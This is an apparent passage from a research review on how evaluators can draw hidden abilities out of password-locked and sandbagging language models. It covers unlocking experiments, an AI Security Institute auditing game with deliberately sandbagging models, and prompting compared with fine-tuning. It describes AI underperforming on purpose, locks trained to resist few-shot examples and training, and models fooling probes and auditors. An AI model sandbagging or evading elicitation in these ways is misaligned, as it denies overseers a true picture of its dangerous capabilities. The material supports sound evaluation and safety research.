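An evaluator may have demonstrations for only part of the field being tested. To simulate this, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 512 demonstrations from one domain, such as algebra, and tested it on the others. In mathematics, this worked as well as using demonstrations from every domain. On MMLU it usually worked, but less consistently. Code demonstrations also helped unlock mathematics in a model locked on both. Unlocking still spread between domains when each had its own password, although those locks were weaker from the start.

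This is encouraging for evaluators, who could perhaps use demonstrations from a harmless domain to unlock a dangerous one. However, the lock had been trained on all of these domains. The researchers also tried leaving one domain out of that training and then fine-tuning on demonstrations from it, which they describe as not very effective. The lock had spread to the omitted domain anyway, and undoing it there took about as many demonstrations as in a model locked on that domain directly. The detailed results cover accuracy only in the omitted domain, so they are weak evidence about how far unlocking spreads from it to other domains.

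### When nobody can write a good demonstration

For some dangerous tasks, evaluators cannot produce a correct solution but can test whether a solution is correct, which is all that reinforcement learning requires. In the simplest version Greenblatt and colleagues used, the locked model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding and critique abilities when the locked behaviour was good enough to produce some correct answers. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia 1B, because Pythia solves so few of the problems that there were few correct answers to reinforce. When the locked model produced tokens from a fixed random distribution, there were almost none. Training first on a few mediocre demonstrations often helped, because it made the locked model more likely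 to succeed.

An earlier blog post that introduced the idea, *Password-locked models*, describes a lock built to exploit this weakness. The task was to add single-digit numbers while writing out the steps. Without the password, the model correctly added as many as six numbers, but when there were seven to ten, it left out every number after the sixth. Reinforcement learning barely improved accuracy on the longer sums in any of four models. In two of them, training also worsened the model's performance with the password, so the failure may partly reflect poor training. The author thought more training might solve this task but expected that a similar one could defeat the method.

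### Locks present from the start of training

Fine-tuning might undo these locks easily only because fine-tuning created them. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers of 18 million parameters from scratch on an artificial task: applying a series of simple functions to four numbers. Without the password, the model had to treat half of the 32 functions as if they did nothing.

Models that learned the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned the task first and the lock afterwards. All of them eventually unlocked after a small number of demonstrations, which partly answers the objection. But the models are tiny, and an ability that a large model learned to withhold during its main training could be harder to recover than this experiment suggests.

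### The lock trained on a correct example

The multiple-choice lock differs from the others in that every MMLU prompt, in training and testing, began with one question and its correct answer. This matters for prompting because the model learned to answer badly right after seeing a correct answer whenever the password was absent. Greenblatt and colleagues chose this design so that the model would depart from the pattern set by correct examples.

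If the model learned to answer the last question badly whatever came before it, the Bayesian law predicts that a thousand correct examples would be as useless as one. But the model may have learned to answer badly only after a single solved question, which fits the training data equally well because each training question followed exactly one example. In that case, a prompt with 200 solved questions might reveal the hidden ability, since it looks unlike anything in that training. The experiments cannot distinguish between these rules because the researchers did not vary the number of examples in the MMLU prompts.

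In its advice to evaluators, the paper cites the MMLU results as evidence that few-shot prompting is sometimes not enough. That is true of this model, but the prompt contained only a single example, and the lock was trained to resist it. Fine-tuning, by comparison, used a few hundred demonstrations. The natural test would be to put the same demonstrations in the prompt, with and without the password. The scores with the password would show whether the model could handle such a long prompt.

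Readers noticed the gap. A commenter on a blog post about the paper by Roger and Greenblatt asked whether any experiment compared fine-tuning with putting the same number of examples in the prompt. Another reader had earlier asked how performance changes with the number of examples, and a conference reviewer wanted a few-shot or many-shot baseline.

One of the paper's authors replied that they had not run the comparison and doubted it would be informative. The author argued that a scheming model can decide not to follow the pattern in the examples, and that it is easy to train a model to ignore them. The researchers also warn in the paper that their models seem a poor fit for testing prompting methods, because they made no special effort to make the models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training).

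These points imply that a result on a locked model depends as much on how the model was locked as on the prompting method. Whether examples reveal the hidden ability may depend on whether the model was trained to keep hiding it when shown examples. This is a good reason not to judge many-shot prompting by one locked model, but a weaker reason not to run the experiment. Researchers could train models to hide an ability with zero, one and ten examples in the prompt, then test each with up to several hundred. This would show how much training it takes before long prompts no longer reveal the ability, which would be useful to evaluators whether or not the answer carries over to schemers.

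The researchers later ran a small check on the locked mathematics model, which they had not trained to resist examples. They put between one and ten solved problems in the prompt. Accuracy stayed low without the password and was high with it, except in the longest prompts, which were cut off because they did not fit. The high scores with the password show that the examples did not confuse the model. Only the password or something very close to it unlocked the ability.

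With only ten examples, this result could mean that the model ignored everything except the password, or that the examples were slowly shifting it towards good answers. At the low efficiencies fitted to real models, ten examples would have little visible effect. A test with hundreds of examples could distinguish these explanations, but it would need a model with a longer context window.

### Models told to underperform

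Later researchers have used examples to try to elicit other kinds of hidden ability. The most useful results come from *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026). In the main experiments, the researchers left the models' weights unchanged and used a prompt that gave each model a reason to underperform and instructed it to do so. They then added five correctly answered questions to the prompt. For comparison, they fine-tuned the models on four correct demonstrations using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

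The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU and on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. Guessing would score about 25% on either.

| Model | MMLU, told to underperform | MMLU, five examples | MMLU, fine-tuned | WMDP, told to underperform | WMDP, five examples | WMDP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 64.9 | 24.8 | 19.9 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 57.1 | 30.3 | 63.8 | 48.3 |
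| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 | 48.8 | 48.3 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 74.5 | 14.5 | 22.4 | 57.9 |

Five examples almost completely overcame the instruction in Qwen but did little in GPT-OSS and Llama. Qwen scored 73% on MMLU, close to the 74% achieved by full fine-tuning on sixteen demonstrations. An evaluator who tried only the examples on Llama would have reported scores below chance, even though fine-tuning on four demonstrations raised its score to 74%.

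The examples lowered Mistral's scores. On ARC-Challenge, the school science test, its accuracy fell from 16.5% to 6.4%. The examples may have helped the model follow its instruction to fail by making the questions or the format clearer. A model that guessed would get about a quarter of the answers right, so one that gets 6% right must usually be recognizing the correct answer and avoiding it, unless it is giving invalid answers, which an evaluator should check. A score well below guessing on a multiple-choice test is therefore a warning sign even when no prompt raises the score.

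These results don't show what a long prompt would do, because the researchers tried only five examples. Llama's small gain might grow with fifty examples, or it might be the most that examples can achieve. Instructed sandbagging is also an unusual case for many-shot prompting, because the instruction to fail is in the same prompt as the examples and conflicts with them.

### Opening trained locks with five examples

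Niyigaba and colleagues also tested four Mistral models that other researchers had trained to hide an ability. Two had ordinary password locks, which made them answer incorrectly without the password. The other two had also been trained with circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal representations when the password is missing and is meant to make the lock harder to undo.

Besides examples and fine-tuning, the researchers tried a prefill, which starts the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to answering correctly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

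| Locked Mistral model | Five examples | Prefill | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password lock, base | 57.8 | 57.0 | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| Password lock, instruct | 51.4 | 50.3 | 21.5 | 17.8 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8 | 60.8 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 28.1 | 25.4 | 34.0 | 29.4 |

On the ordinary locks, five examples in the prompt worked much better than either kind of fine-tuning. This is the best evidence so far that a prompt of correct examples can open a trained lock. The result agrees with the Bayesian law's prediction for a model that has simply learned to give wrong answers, but it covers only one number of examples, so it cannot be used to test the shape of the curve.

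The comparison is not enough to conclude that prompting is stronger than fine-tuning, because the number of demonstrations used for fine-tuning is not given. If it was four, as in the experiments with instructed models, Greenblatt and colleagues would have expected fine-tuning to do poorly on multiple choice. The fine-tuning scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for full fine-tuning on the base model.

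Five examples left the circuit-broken base model at 27%, while a prefill of a few words at the start of its reply brought it to 61%. Both methods change only the text that the model sees, so prompting could bring out the ability even though the examples did not. A failed search with examples can therefore be misleading, and it is worth trying prefills too where the service allows them.

The study's main proposal needs access to the model's internals. The researchers recorded the activity of attention heads, components that pick out information from earlier text, and measured which heads tended to vary together. When a model was underperforming, heads that normally worked as a group became less closely connected. When the researchers switched off the heads that had lost the most connections, the underperforming model's accuracy rose, while its performance when answering honestly hardly changed.

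Switching off the selected heads and giving five examples raised Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score from 20% to 47%, whereas switching off randomly chosen heads with the same examples gave 25%. In Mistral 24B, the selected heads and examples together gave only 19%, while switching off the selected heads without examples gave 53% in a separate comparison. The two experiments may have switched off different numbers of heads, but the gap suggests that the examples lowered the score.

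The method also did little for one of the locked mathematics models from the 2024 experiments, which reached only 11%. Locked models evidently differ a lot in which methods unlock them, and the reason may not be obvious.

### A longer prompt against hidden knowledge

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports a test with more examples, but on models trained to keep a secret rather than hide a skill. The researchers wrote one fixed prompt of about 8,000 tokens. In each example, a user shared a secret and asked the assistant not to reveal it, but the assistant revealed it. The prompt was largely ineffective on all the secret-keeping models.

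The paper gives two likely reasons. Gemma 2 9B, one of the models, can take in only about 8,000 tokens, so the prompt could not be longer. The examples were also generic. For one model, whose secret was a constraint encoded in Base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters), preliminary tests went better with examples of an assistant decoding other such constraints. The researchers left that prompt out of the final comparison because it relied on the auditor already knowing how the secret was encoded.

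Evaluators of dangerous abilities know which task they are testing, so they can write examples of it without knowing why the model fails. The negative result is therefore less discouraging for someone testing whether a model can design a particular experiment than for someone looking for an unknown secret.

### How locked models differ from natural sandbagging

A model that sandbags without being trained to may be harder to unlock than a locked model. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a lock can be as simple as answering badly whenever the password is absent. A model that sandbags on its own could respond to much more of the context. Locked models were also trained directly on good answers in the examples that contained the password, which may make those answers easier to elicit. A model that sandbags on its own might never have produced a good answer to the dangerous question and would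 have to work one out.

Roger and Greenblatt add that nobody controls how a password-locked model generalizes from new training. A scheming model might steer its own generalization to some extent, for example by improving on the algebra problems it sees in training while continuing to fail at geometry. The encouraging results on unlocking across subjects may therefore not carry over to such a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also cautions that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag because of emergent goals or their own reasoning.

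Roger and Greenblatt suggest, however, that future schemers could need fewer demonstrations than locked models, since more capable models generally learn from less data. They thought 100 ideal demonstrations would probably close 95% of the performance gap in a scheming model on a task as narrow as competition mathematics. This judgement is about fine-tuning, and the experiments provide no evidence for a similar figure for prompting. They also think locked models are an imperfect substitute for models that fail unintentionally, because the good answer may be less prominent in a model that has never had a reason to produce it.

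A developer who wanted to conceal an ability could build something much closer to a password-locked model. *Password-locked models* argues that an outside auditor who can only send prompts could not reliably evaluate such a model, even through the same interface the developer's staff use, because the staff would know the password. Access to fine-tuning would help only if the developer had not tampered with that too. Many-shot prompting could fail in this case because it is easy to train a model to ignore examples.

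The post's main recommendation was to test evaluators with locked models. An organization could occasionally give its evaluation team a locked model that looks harmless without the password, and see whether the team estimates the model's abilities correctly.

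## A blind test: the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a blind test with researchers from Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes how a red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which hid abilities. A blue team of the same size had to work out which ones, without knowing how the red team had made them. The red team designed the honest models to look suspicious, so the exercise also tested whether evaluators could tell a hidden ability from an ordinary improvement. Most experiments on locked models test only whether a method raises the score.

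The red team chose the tests for the game and had to prove that each sandbagging model had hidden abilities. It used password locks, and a model qualified only if its password raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. An honest model could score no more than five points below the model it came from on any test.

The blue team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to rate every sandbagger at 90% or more and every honest model at 50% or less, and support each accusation with evidence a referee could follow. The rules barred it from comparing the five models with one another or trying to identify their originals, because a real evaluator usually has one unfamiliar model and nothing similar to compare it with. The team had one model it knew to be honest, the small Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

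In a trial round with simpler models and a limit of 40 person-hours, the blue team correctly judged four of five models. It caught one sandbagger because the errors in its code looked deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. The red team had trained that model on deliberately bad answers. The blue team missed another sandbagger, which had learned from the real mistakes of weaker models. For the main game, the red team had both sandbaggers imitate a weaker model, and it gave some of the models odd habits to attract false suspicion.

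### The models and the tests

| Model | Made from | What the red team did |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B | Sandbags on many tasks by imitating Llama 3.1 8B |
| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B | Sandbags only on hacking challenges; also overuses double negatives and repeats answer options |
| Baobab | Devstral Small | Honest; has the same odd habits as Oak |
| Maple | Mistral Large | Honest; sometimes switches to Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning |
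| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B | Honest; has 300 extra layers that do nothing, so it looks like a 73-billion-parameter model |

Cedar's password was a set of special tokens at the very start of the prompt. Oak's was two-space indentation in the description of its tools. Oak worked properly with two spaces and underperformed with the usual four.

The five tests were BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), BigCodeBench (code completion), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Intercode CTF (78 hacking challenges in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden string) and tic-tac-toe. With its password, Cedar's score rose from 75% to 90% on the puzzles, from 31% to 58% on hacking and from 59% to 96% at tic-tac-toe. Oak's score rose from 28% to 41% on hacking. The blue team did not have to judge Baobab and Maple on hacking, where extra training had lowered their scores, or Oak and Yew at tic-tac-toe,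 where many games timed out.

### Phase one: prompting without training

The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used deception probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity.

The blue team based most of its verdicts on prompting. It expected a sandbagger to improve much more than an honest model when the prompt changed. The team tried sixteen additions to the instructions, including psalms, a request to answer as the physicist Richard Feynman, a fake administrator's override and orders to do badly. It also tried demonstrations of successful solutions.

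The team ranked these prompts by how suspicious an improvement would be. Garbled text or a psalm should not help an honest model, so a gain from either would be highly suspicious. Demonstrations help honest models too, so they ranked near the bottom, above only task-specific instructions.

This reasoning failed because honest models also improved with irrelevant prompts. Different models responded to different prompts, so Llama 3.1 8B was a poor guide to how an honest model would behave. Cedar improved less than Yew and Llama 3.1 8B did. The researchers later compared every combination of model and test and found that prompts had raised scores no more when a model was sandbagging than when it was not.

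The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the blue team gave each model after each phase.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the blue team's verdict was correct for only one of the five models, Oak, which is worse than tossing a coin for each model would do on average. The team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its members probably exaggerated their confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a successful accusation, but they still leaned the wrong way on the other four models.

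Even the verdict on Oak rested partly on a mistake. The blue team was most suspicious (92%) of Oak's puzzle score, although Oak's lock did not cover the puzzles. The team put the probability of sandbagging on hacking at 75%, after one prompt raised Oak's score by 8 points. That gain could have been luck, because if the team ran each of the 78 challenges once, the best of sixteen useless prompts would beat the model's true score by up to about 9 points on average.

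The deception probes did better, giving Cedar high scores on many tests, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act on the result. The double negatives in Baobab and Oak also triggered the probes, as the red team had hoped. Reading transcripts produced more false alarms. An automated reviewer flagged Baobab for sandbagging on the science test partly because its 49.9% accuracy was suspiciously close to half.

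### How little the game tested demonstrations

The researchers conclude that prompting is unreliable for finding sandbagging, but their evidence doesn't cover many-shot prompting. Their full comparison after the game tested the sixteen written prompts and left out demonstrations. They report only one result for demonstrations alone, Maple's at tic-tac-toe. That prompt contained a single example, and nobody in the game tried one with hundreds.

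The most useful evidence about demonstrations comes from how the red team built Cedar. Models with earlier versions of the lock, trained only on ordinary prompts, performed much better when the prompt included a few solved problems. The red team responded by varying the training prompts, including two or five solved mathematics problems in some of them. So a developer who wanted to stop a few demonstrations from opening the simpler lock needed only to add some few-shot prompts to the training data.

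It is unknown whether hundreds of demonstrations would unlock Cedar. Its training examples were at most 1,024 tokens long, so the lock might fail on a much longer prompt, as with the multiple-choice lock in the earlier experiments. Length alone does not seem to break the lock, since Cedar kept underperforming through hacking challenges that ran over many turns. But those transcripts were full of Cedar's own poor work rather than the correct solutions a many-shot prompt would contain. The researchers have released the models, so others could run this experiment.

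### One game of tic-tac-toe

In the tic-tac-toe test, the model makes its moves by calling software tools. It plays against an opponent that never makes a mistake, and it succeeds if it wins or draws. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 97% of its games, while Maple, a much larger model, succeeded in 5%. When the blue team put a record of one successful game in the prompt, Maple's success rate rose to 48%.

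Maple, a large model, was failing at tic-tac-toe, which a small model had nearly mastered, and a single example closed almost half of the gap. The blue team took the jump as strong evidence that Maple was sandbagging at the game, and put the probability at 90%.

Maple was not hiding any ability. The Mistral model it came from succeeded in only 4% of games. The researchers give two reasons for the improvement. The example showed how to call the tools correctly, so Maple made fewer invalid calls. The opponent also always gave the same reply to the same move, so a model could succeed every time by copying the moves in the example. The gain from better tool calls is ordinary elicitation, because the example corrected a misunderstanding about format. The gain from copying is closer to what the French-English dictionary in the prompt provided, because the example supplied the answer.

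The blue team could not have learned this from the honest reference model. That model already succeeded in 97% of games, so an example could barely improve its score or show how much an honest model might gain. An opponent that varied its replies would have made the copied moves far less useful. The team could also have checked how many of Maple's successful games repeated the example move for move.

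### Phase two: training on one correct transcript

The blue team, which had not been told how it did in phase one, then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the same five models. For each test, it could use up to sixteen demonstrations written by a stronger model. It used one, because it expected this to bring out a sandbagger's hidden abilities but do little for an honest model.

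For each test, the team looked for a question that a stronger Claude model reliably solved and the model under investigation reliably failed. It trained the latter on Claude's solution for up to 64 passes, measured its score at several points and kept the best one. Choosing the best score slightly inflates the gains for both honest and sandbagging models.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after this training. It includes results the researchers obtained after the game, and adds Llama 3.3 70B, the model both sandbaggers are based on.

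| Test | Cedar | Oak | Baobab | Maple | Yew | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 75 → 92 | 80 → 87 | 92 → 92 | 91 → 91 | 63 → 69 | 61 → 71 | 89 → 91 |
| Code | 44 → 53 | 53 → 59 | 53 → 55 | 57 → 57 | 40 → 40 | 39 → 47 | 48 → 50 |
| Science | 37 → 54 | 49 → 54 | 55 → 65 | 49 → 54 | 26 → 35 | 30 → 36 | 50 → 55 |
| Hacking | 31 → 59 | 28 → 64 | – | – | 18 → 25 | 21 → 25 | 57 → 63 |
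| Tic-tac-toe | 59 → 100 | – | 28 → 98 | 5 → 59 | – | 97 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

Cedar improved on every test and always finished above the score it reached with its password. The blue team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The same method would almost certainly have exposed Oak, whose hacking score more than doubled when the researchers later tried the method on it, but the blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on a test that used tools.

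Training Cedar on one science transcript had raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41, so training on one test clearly helped on others. As a shortcut, the team therefore trained Oak on a puzzle transcript and a coding transcript. The team saw no improvement on hacking and wrongly lowered its probability that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. Cedar hid many abilities behind one lock, and training it on any test except tic-tac-toe also raised its scores on the others. Oak hid one ability, and training it on tasks where it was already trying left that ability hidden. An evaluator who has only harmless demonstrations from a neighbouring field could make the same mistake with a model that sandbags selectively.

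The blue team also misjudged two honest models, Baobab and Yew. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the team left it at 92%. The team never trained Yew and left it at 95%, although later results show it making gains similar to those of Llama 3.1 8B, of which Yew is a padded copy. Maple, another honest model, fell to 49%, just under the limit for clearing a model. In total, the team judged two of the five models correctly, Cedar and Maple.

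Oak's result also shows that a password does not always reveal everything a locked model can do. Oak scored 41% on hacking with its password and 64% after training, close to the 63% that Llama 3.3 70B reached after the same training. Many of Oak's failures came from a small formatting error in its tool calls, and the red team noted that more forgiving software might have removed the gap between the locked and unlocked scores. A correct transcript in the prompt would have shown Oak the right format, but the researchers do not report whether Oak would have followed it.

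### Raising a score is easier than explaining it

A method for removing underperformance only has to work on every model that underperforms. If it also raises the scores of honest models, the evaluator gets a better estimate of what they can do. But to detect sandbagging, the evaluator has to know why a score rose, and the size of the gain doesn't reliably show this. Baobab, which was honest, gained 10 points on science, while Cedar gained 9 on code, where it was holding back slightly.

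Taylor and Bloom, commenting on their own exercise in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, argue that a password lock has the same structure as an honest model's failure to show its full ability, since in both cases the model does better when its circumstances change. They think the red team should either have trained the honest models to their full ability before the game or made sandbaggers that differed from them more clearly, for example by understanding that they were underperforming. Without such a difference, the blue team was trying to infer a motive from scores that might not reflect one.

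An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability often doesn't need to know why it first scored low, because a safety case depends on what the model can do. The researchers therefore recommend that developers look into training models on examples of the evaluation task before testing them for dangerous abilities. The tic-tac-toe result is a reason for caution here too, because Maple's 48% was poor evidence that it could play tic-tac-toe, as well as poor evidence of sandbagging.

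Detecting sandbagging also matters for other decisions about a model. The AI Security Institute's short public summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, points out that a model caught sandbagging might also be deceptive in other ways. A developer who restored the model's score without learning why it was low would miss that warning.

Prompting became informative when the researchers compared each model with its original. Sandbaggers generally gained more from a change of prompt than the models they came from did. Comparing the two removes the prompt's effect on any model of that type, such as clarifying the format, and leaves its effect on what the red team had added. The choice of comparison also matters for the training results. Cedar's 9-point gain on code was close to the 8 points that Llama 3.1 8B gained, but well above the 2 points gained by Llama 3.3 70B, Cedar's original.

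Few evaluators could make this comparison, because they would need a version of the model that is about as capable and that they know to be honest. A developer might share versions from before the final stages of training, but the researchers think it unlikely that any would meet both conditions.

### How far the results carry

The game had one blue team, and even with the trial round it covered only ten models. If each verdict in the main game counts as an independent trial, two correct out of five is compatible with a true success rate from about 5% to 85%. The exercise therefore shows some ways evaluators can go wrong, but not how often. Taylor and Bloom say they would have preferred several blue teams to one team that received more powers halfway through. Both sandbaggers also came from the same original model, and every test, unlike open-ended research, had answers that software could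 check.

The most important limitation is that the red team directly trained for underperformance. A model that sandbags for its own reasons would probably have to work out when and how to fail, and an evaluator might catch it by reading that reasoning. Cedar didn't need to reason about this because it had learned to answer like a weaker model. This may have made its sandbagging unrealistically hard to detect and its hidden abilities unrealistically easy to unlock.

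A later paper, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), supports the concern. It surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them believed anything different from what they said. The game's models were among those for which the evidence was limited. If Cedar does not know that it is underperforming, asking it to confess, as the blue team did, was very unlikely to work.

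Training may also have succeeded in phase two partly because the test models were fragile. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (Basani, Tan and Li) warns that fine-tuning can accidentally erase the behaviour that researchers planted, so the auditing method only appears to have worked. Erasing the underperformance is the goal for an evaluator who only wants the model's full score. But if almost any training would erase it, the result is weak evidence that one transcript would restore full performance in a model whose underperformance is harder to remove.

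*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* describes a stricter test of training, again on models taught to sandbag. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*, the red team knew exactly how the blue team would train the models and could prepare them to resist that training. Fine-tuning on answers from a weaker model still recovered 85% to 94% of performance, though less when the weaker model was only about as good as an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Reinforcement learning failed on its own but worked reliably when combined with fine-tuning. Training may work less well on models that deliberately resist it. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines whether a model that recognizes an attempt to elicit an ability through reinforcement learning could avoid showing that ability, leaving the training nothing to reinforce.

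## Many examples in the prompt compared with fine-tuning on the same examples

The experiments on locked and sandbagging models rarely gave prompting and fine-tuning the same demonstrations, so they do not show which method works better with a given set. Other researchers have made that comparison on ordinary tasks. Their results help an evaluator who can choose between the methods, or who can only prompt and wants to know how much they lose by not fine-tuning. The results are hard to apply to hidden abilities mainly because a higher score on an ordinary task may mean only that one method taught the model more, rather than that it revealed more of what the model could already do.

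### The same examples, in the prompt or in training

Early studies often compared a very large prompted model with a much smaller fine-tuned one. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) used the same seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, for both methods. Each method got 16 examples, and fine-tuning made 40 passes over them. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, or whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers also tested them on trick questions, including sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words.

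On the normal questions, the two methods scored about the same. On the trick questions for one dataset, fine-tuning led by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and by 11 at 13 billion, but the methods were roughly level at 30 billion. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did better at 30 billion too, but this seems to rest on training runs stopped where they scored best on the trick questions, which partly fits the model to the test. Scores for both methods also varied a lot depending on which 16 examples were drawn. OPT's context window could not hold even 32 examples from one of the datasets, so the study doesn't cover many-shot prompting.

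Bertsch and colleagues made the comparison with longer prompts, using classification tasks and Llama 2 7B. Prompting generally beat LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, when there were few examples, and on most datasets LoRA never caught up even with more. Full fine-tuning usually reached the highest score, but it needed far more examples than fit in the prompt. On the dataset with 151 labels, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting at the same number of examples, probably because a classifier needs more data to tell more labels apart.

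*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful recent comparison. It tests three sizes of Gemma 2 on the 23 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, using prompting, fine-tuning, and a combination in which the model is fine-tuned on prompts that contain solved examples, then tested with examples in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy. For prompting alone, it shows the best score from prompts of 1 to 100 examples, where enough examples were available.

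| Method | 2B, 30 examples | 9B, 30 examples | 27B, 30 examples | 2B, about 150 | 9B, about 150 | 27B, about 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.2% | 57.1% | 64.6% | 37.6% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 27.3% | 52.8% | 62.6% | 50.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Both combined | 55.3% | 68.7% | 72.3% | 67.5% | 78.7% | 81.8% |

With 30 examples, prompting scored 2 to 10 points higher than fine-tuning. Increasing the number to 150 didn't improve prompting but raised fine-tuning scores by 10 to 23 points. Prompting's lead at 30 examples also depended on the fine-tuning method. Switching the 9B model from full fine-tuning to LoRA raised its score with 30 examples from 52.8% to 59.1%, slightly above prompting. On 11 easier language tasks, with 50 to 100 examples for each, the two methods scored about the same at 27B (82.5% and 82.6%), and combining them raised the score to 86.4%.

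Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, found a similar crossover between prompting and fine-tuning on mathematics problems with worked solutions. Prompting with three examples matched fine-tuning on 5,000. As the number of examples increased, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got worse. Two Qwen2.5 models built for million-token prompts did sharply worse beyond 900 examples.

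The three prompted examples probably got the model to answer in the expected way, which takes very little data, while the later gains from fine-tuning look more like learning. Three prompted examples therefore shouldn't be treated as equivalent to 5,000 trained ones in general. In the locked mathematics model, where most of the ability was present but suppressed, training on a single demonstration was often enough. Results on ordinary tasks therefore probably understate how well fine-tuning on a few examples works when a model has a large hidden ability.

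Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, invented grammars that generate strings of symbols, so that no model could already know the task. They gave 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters between 1 and 1,024 strings to learn from. They then measured how reliably each model gave correct strings a higher probability than incorrect strings, each of which was one edit away from a correct string. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

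Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With 32 strings in the prompt, the averages for the six model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. When both methods used the same number of strings, fine-tuning was better in most models and its lead grew with more data, though three models of about 7 billion parameters did nearly as well with prompting alone. When the researchers changed some of the grammar's rules for the test, the two methods did equally well, and both worked only for the smallest change.

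This study measures only how well each method teaches a task, and an evaluator looking for hidden abilities may not want the method that teaches best. If fine-tuning on 500 solutions raises a model's score, the model may have learned the task from those solutions rather than already having the ability. This is a reason to use as few training examples as will work.

### Training on prompts that contain examples

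Combining the two methods gave the best average in every column of the table above. With the 27B model, using 30 examples for both prompting and fine-tuning worked about as well as fine-tuning alone on 150. The 27B model also matched Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model that scored 72.8% with prompting. Most of the benefit came from including one example in each training prompt, and the gain levelled off at about five. An evaluator who can train a model therefore has little reason to leave examples out of the prompt.

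The combination is also less sensitive to training settings. Fine-tuning requires choosing a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of passes over the examples. Evaluators usually choose these using solved examples kept out of training, but someone with only 30 solutions to a dangerous task has few to spare. Bornschein and colleagues instead chose the settings by testing on each example before adding it to the training data. When they used one fixed setting for all tasks, fine-tuning alone lost up to 9.5 points, while the combination lost at most 2.7.

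But training with examples in the prompt has side effects. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compared ways of choosing those examples for translation and for turning questions into formal queries. Models trained with random examples gained little from closely related ones at test time. Models trained with examples similar to the question did worse when the prompt had no close match, and more often copied an answer from the prompt. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples in training largely avoided both problems.

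*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes "context addiction". The more demonstrations a model saw in each training prompt, the more its performance depended on whether the demonstrations at test time were helpful or misleading. This held even when every model got the same 128 demonstrations at test time, so the dependence came from training. This dependence is a serious drawback for an evaluator who is unsure whether all the solutions in the prompt are correct.

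*Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) describes a related method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead trains the model's internal representation of the demonstrations. The method did better than ordinary prompting and several forms of LoRA. It requires access to the model's internals, so evaluators who can only send text can't use it.

### Using the same facts in a new way

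Demonstrations can also contain facts, and prompting has a clear advantage over fine-tuning when they do. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and tested whether it could use them in forms it had not seen. They built most of the material from nonsense words so that the model could not already know it.

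| Material | What the model had to do | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities | Name the celebrity from the description, having seen only the name first | Nearly perfect | Near zero |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Reverse the comparison | Better, by a smaller margin | Worse |
| 69 syllogisms | Draw the conclusion | Much better | Above chance |
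| 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects | Handle rephrased facts, reversals and syllogisms | Moderately better | Above chance |
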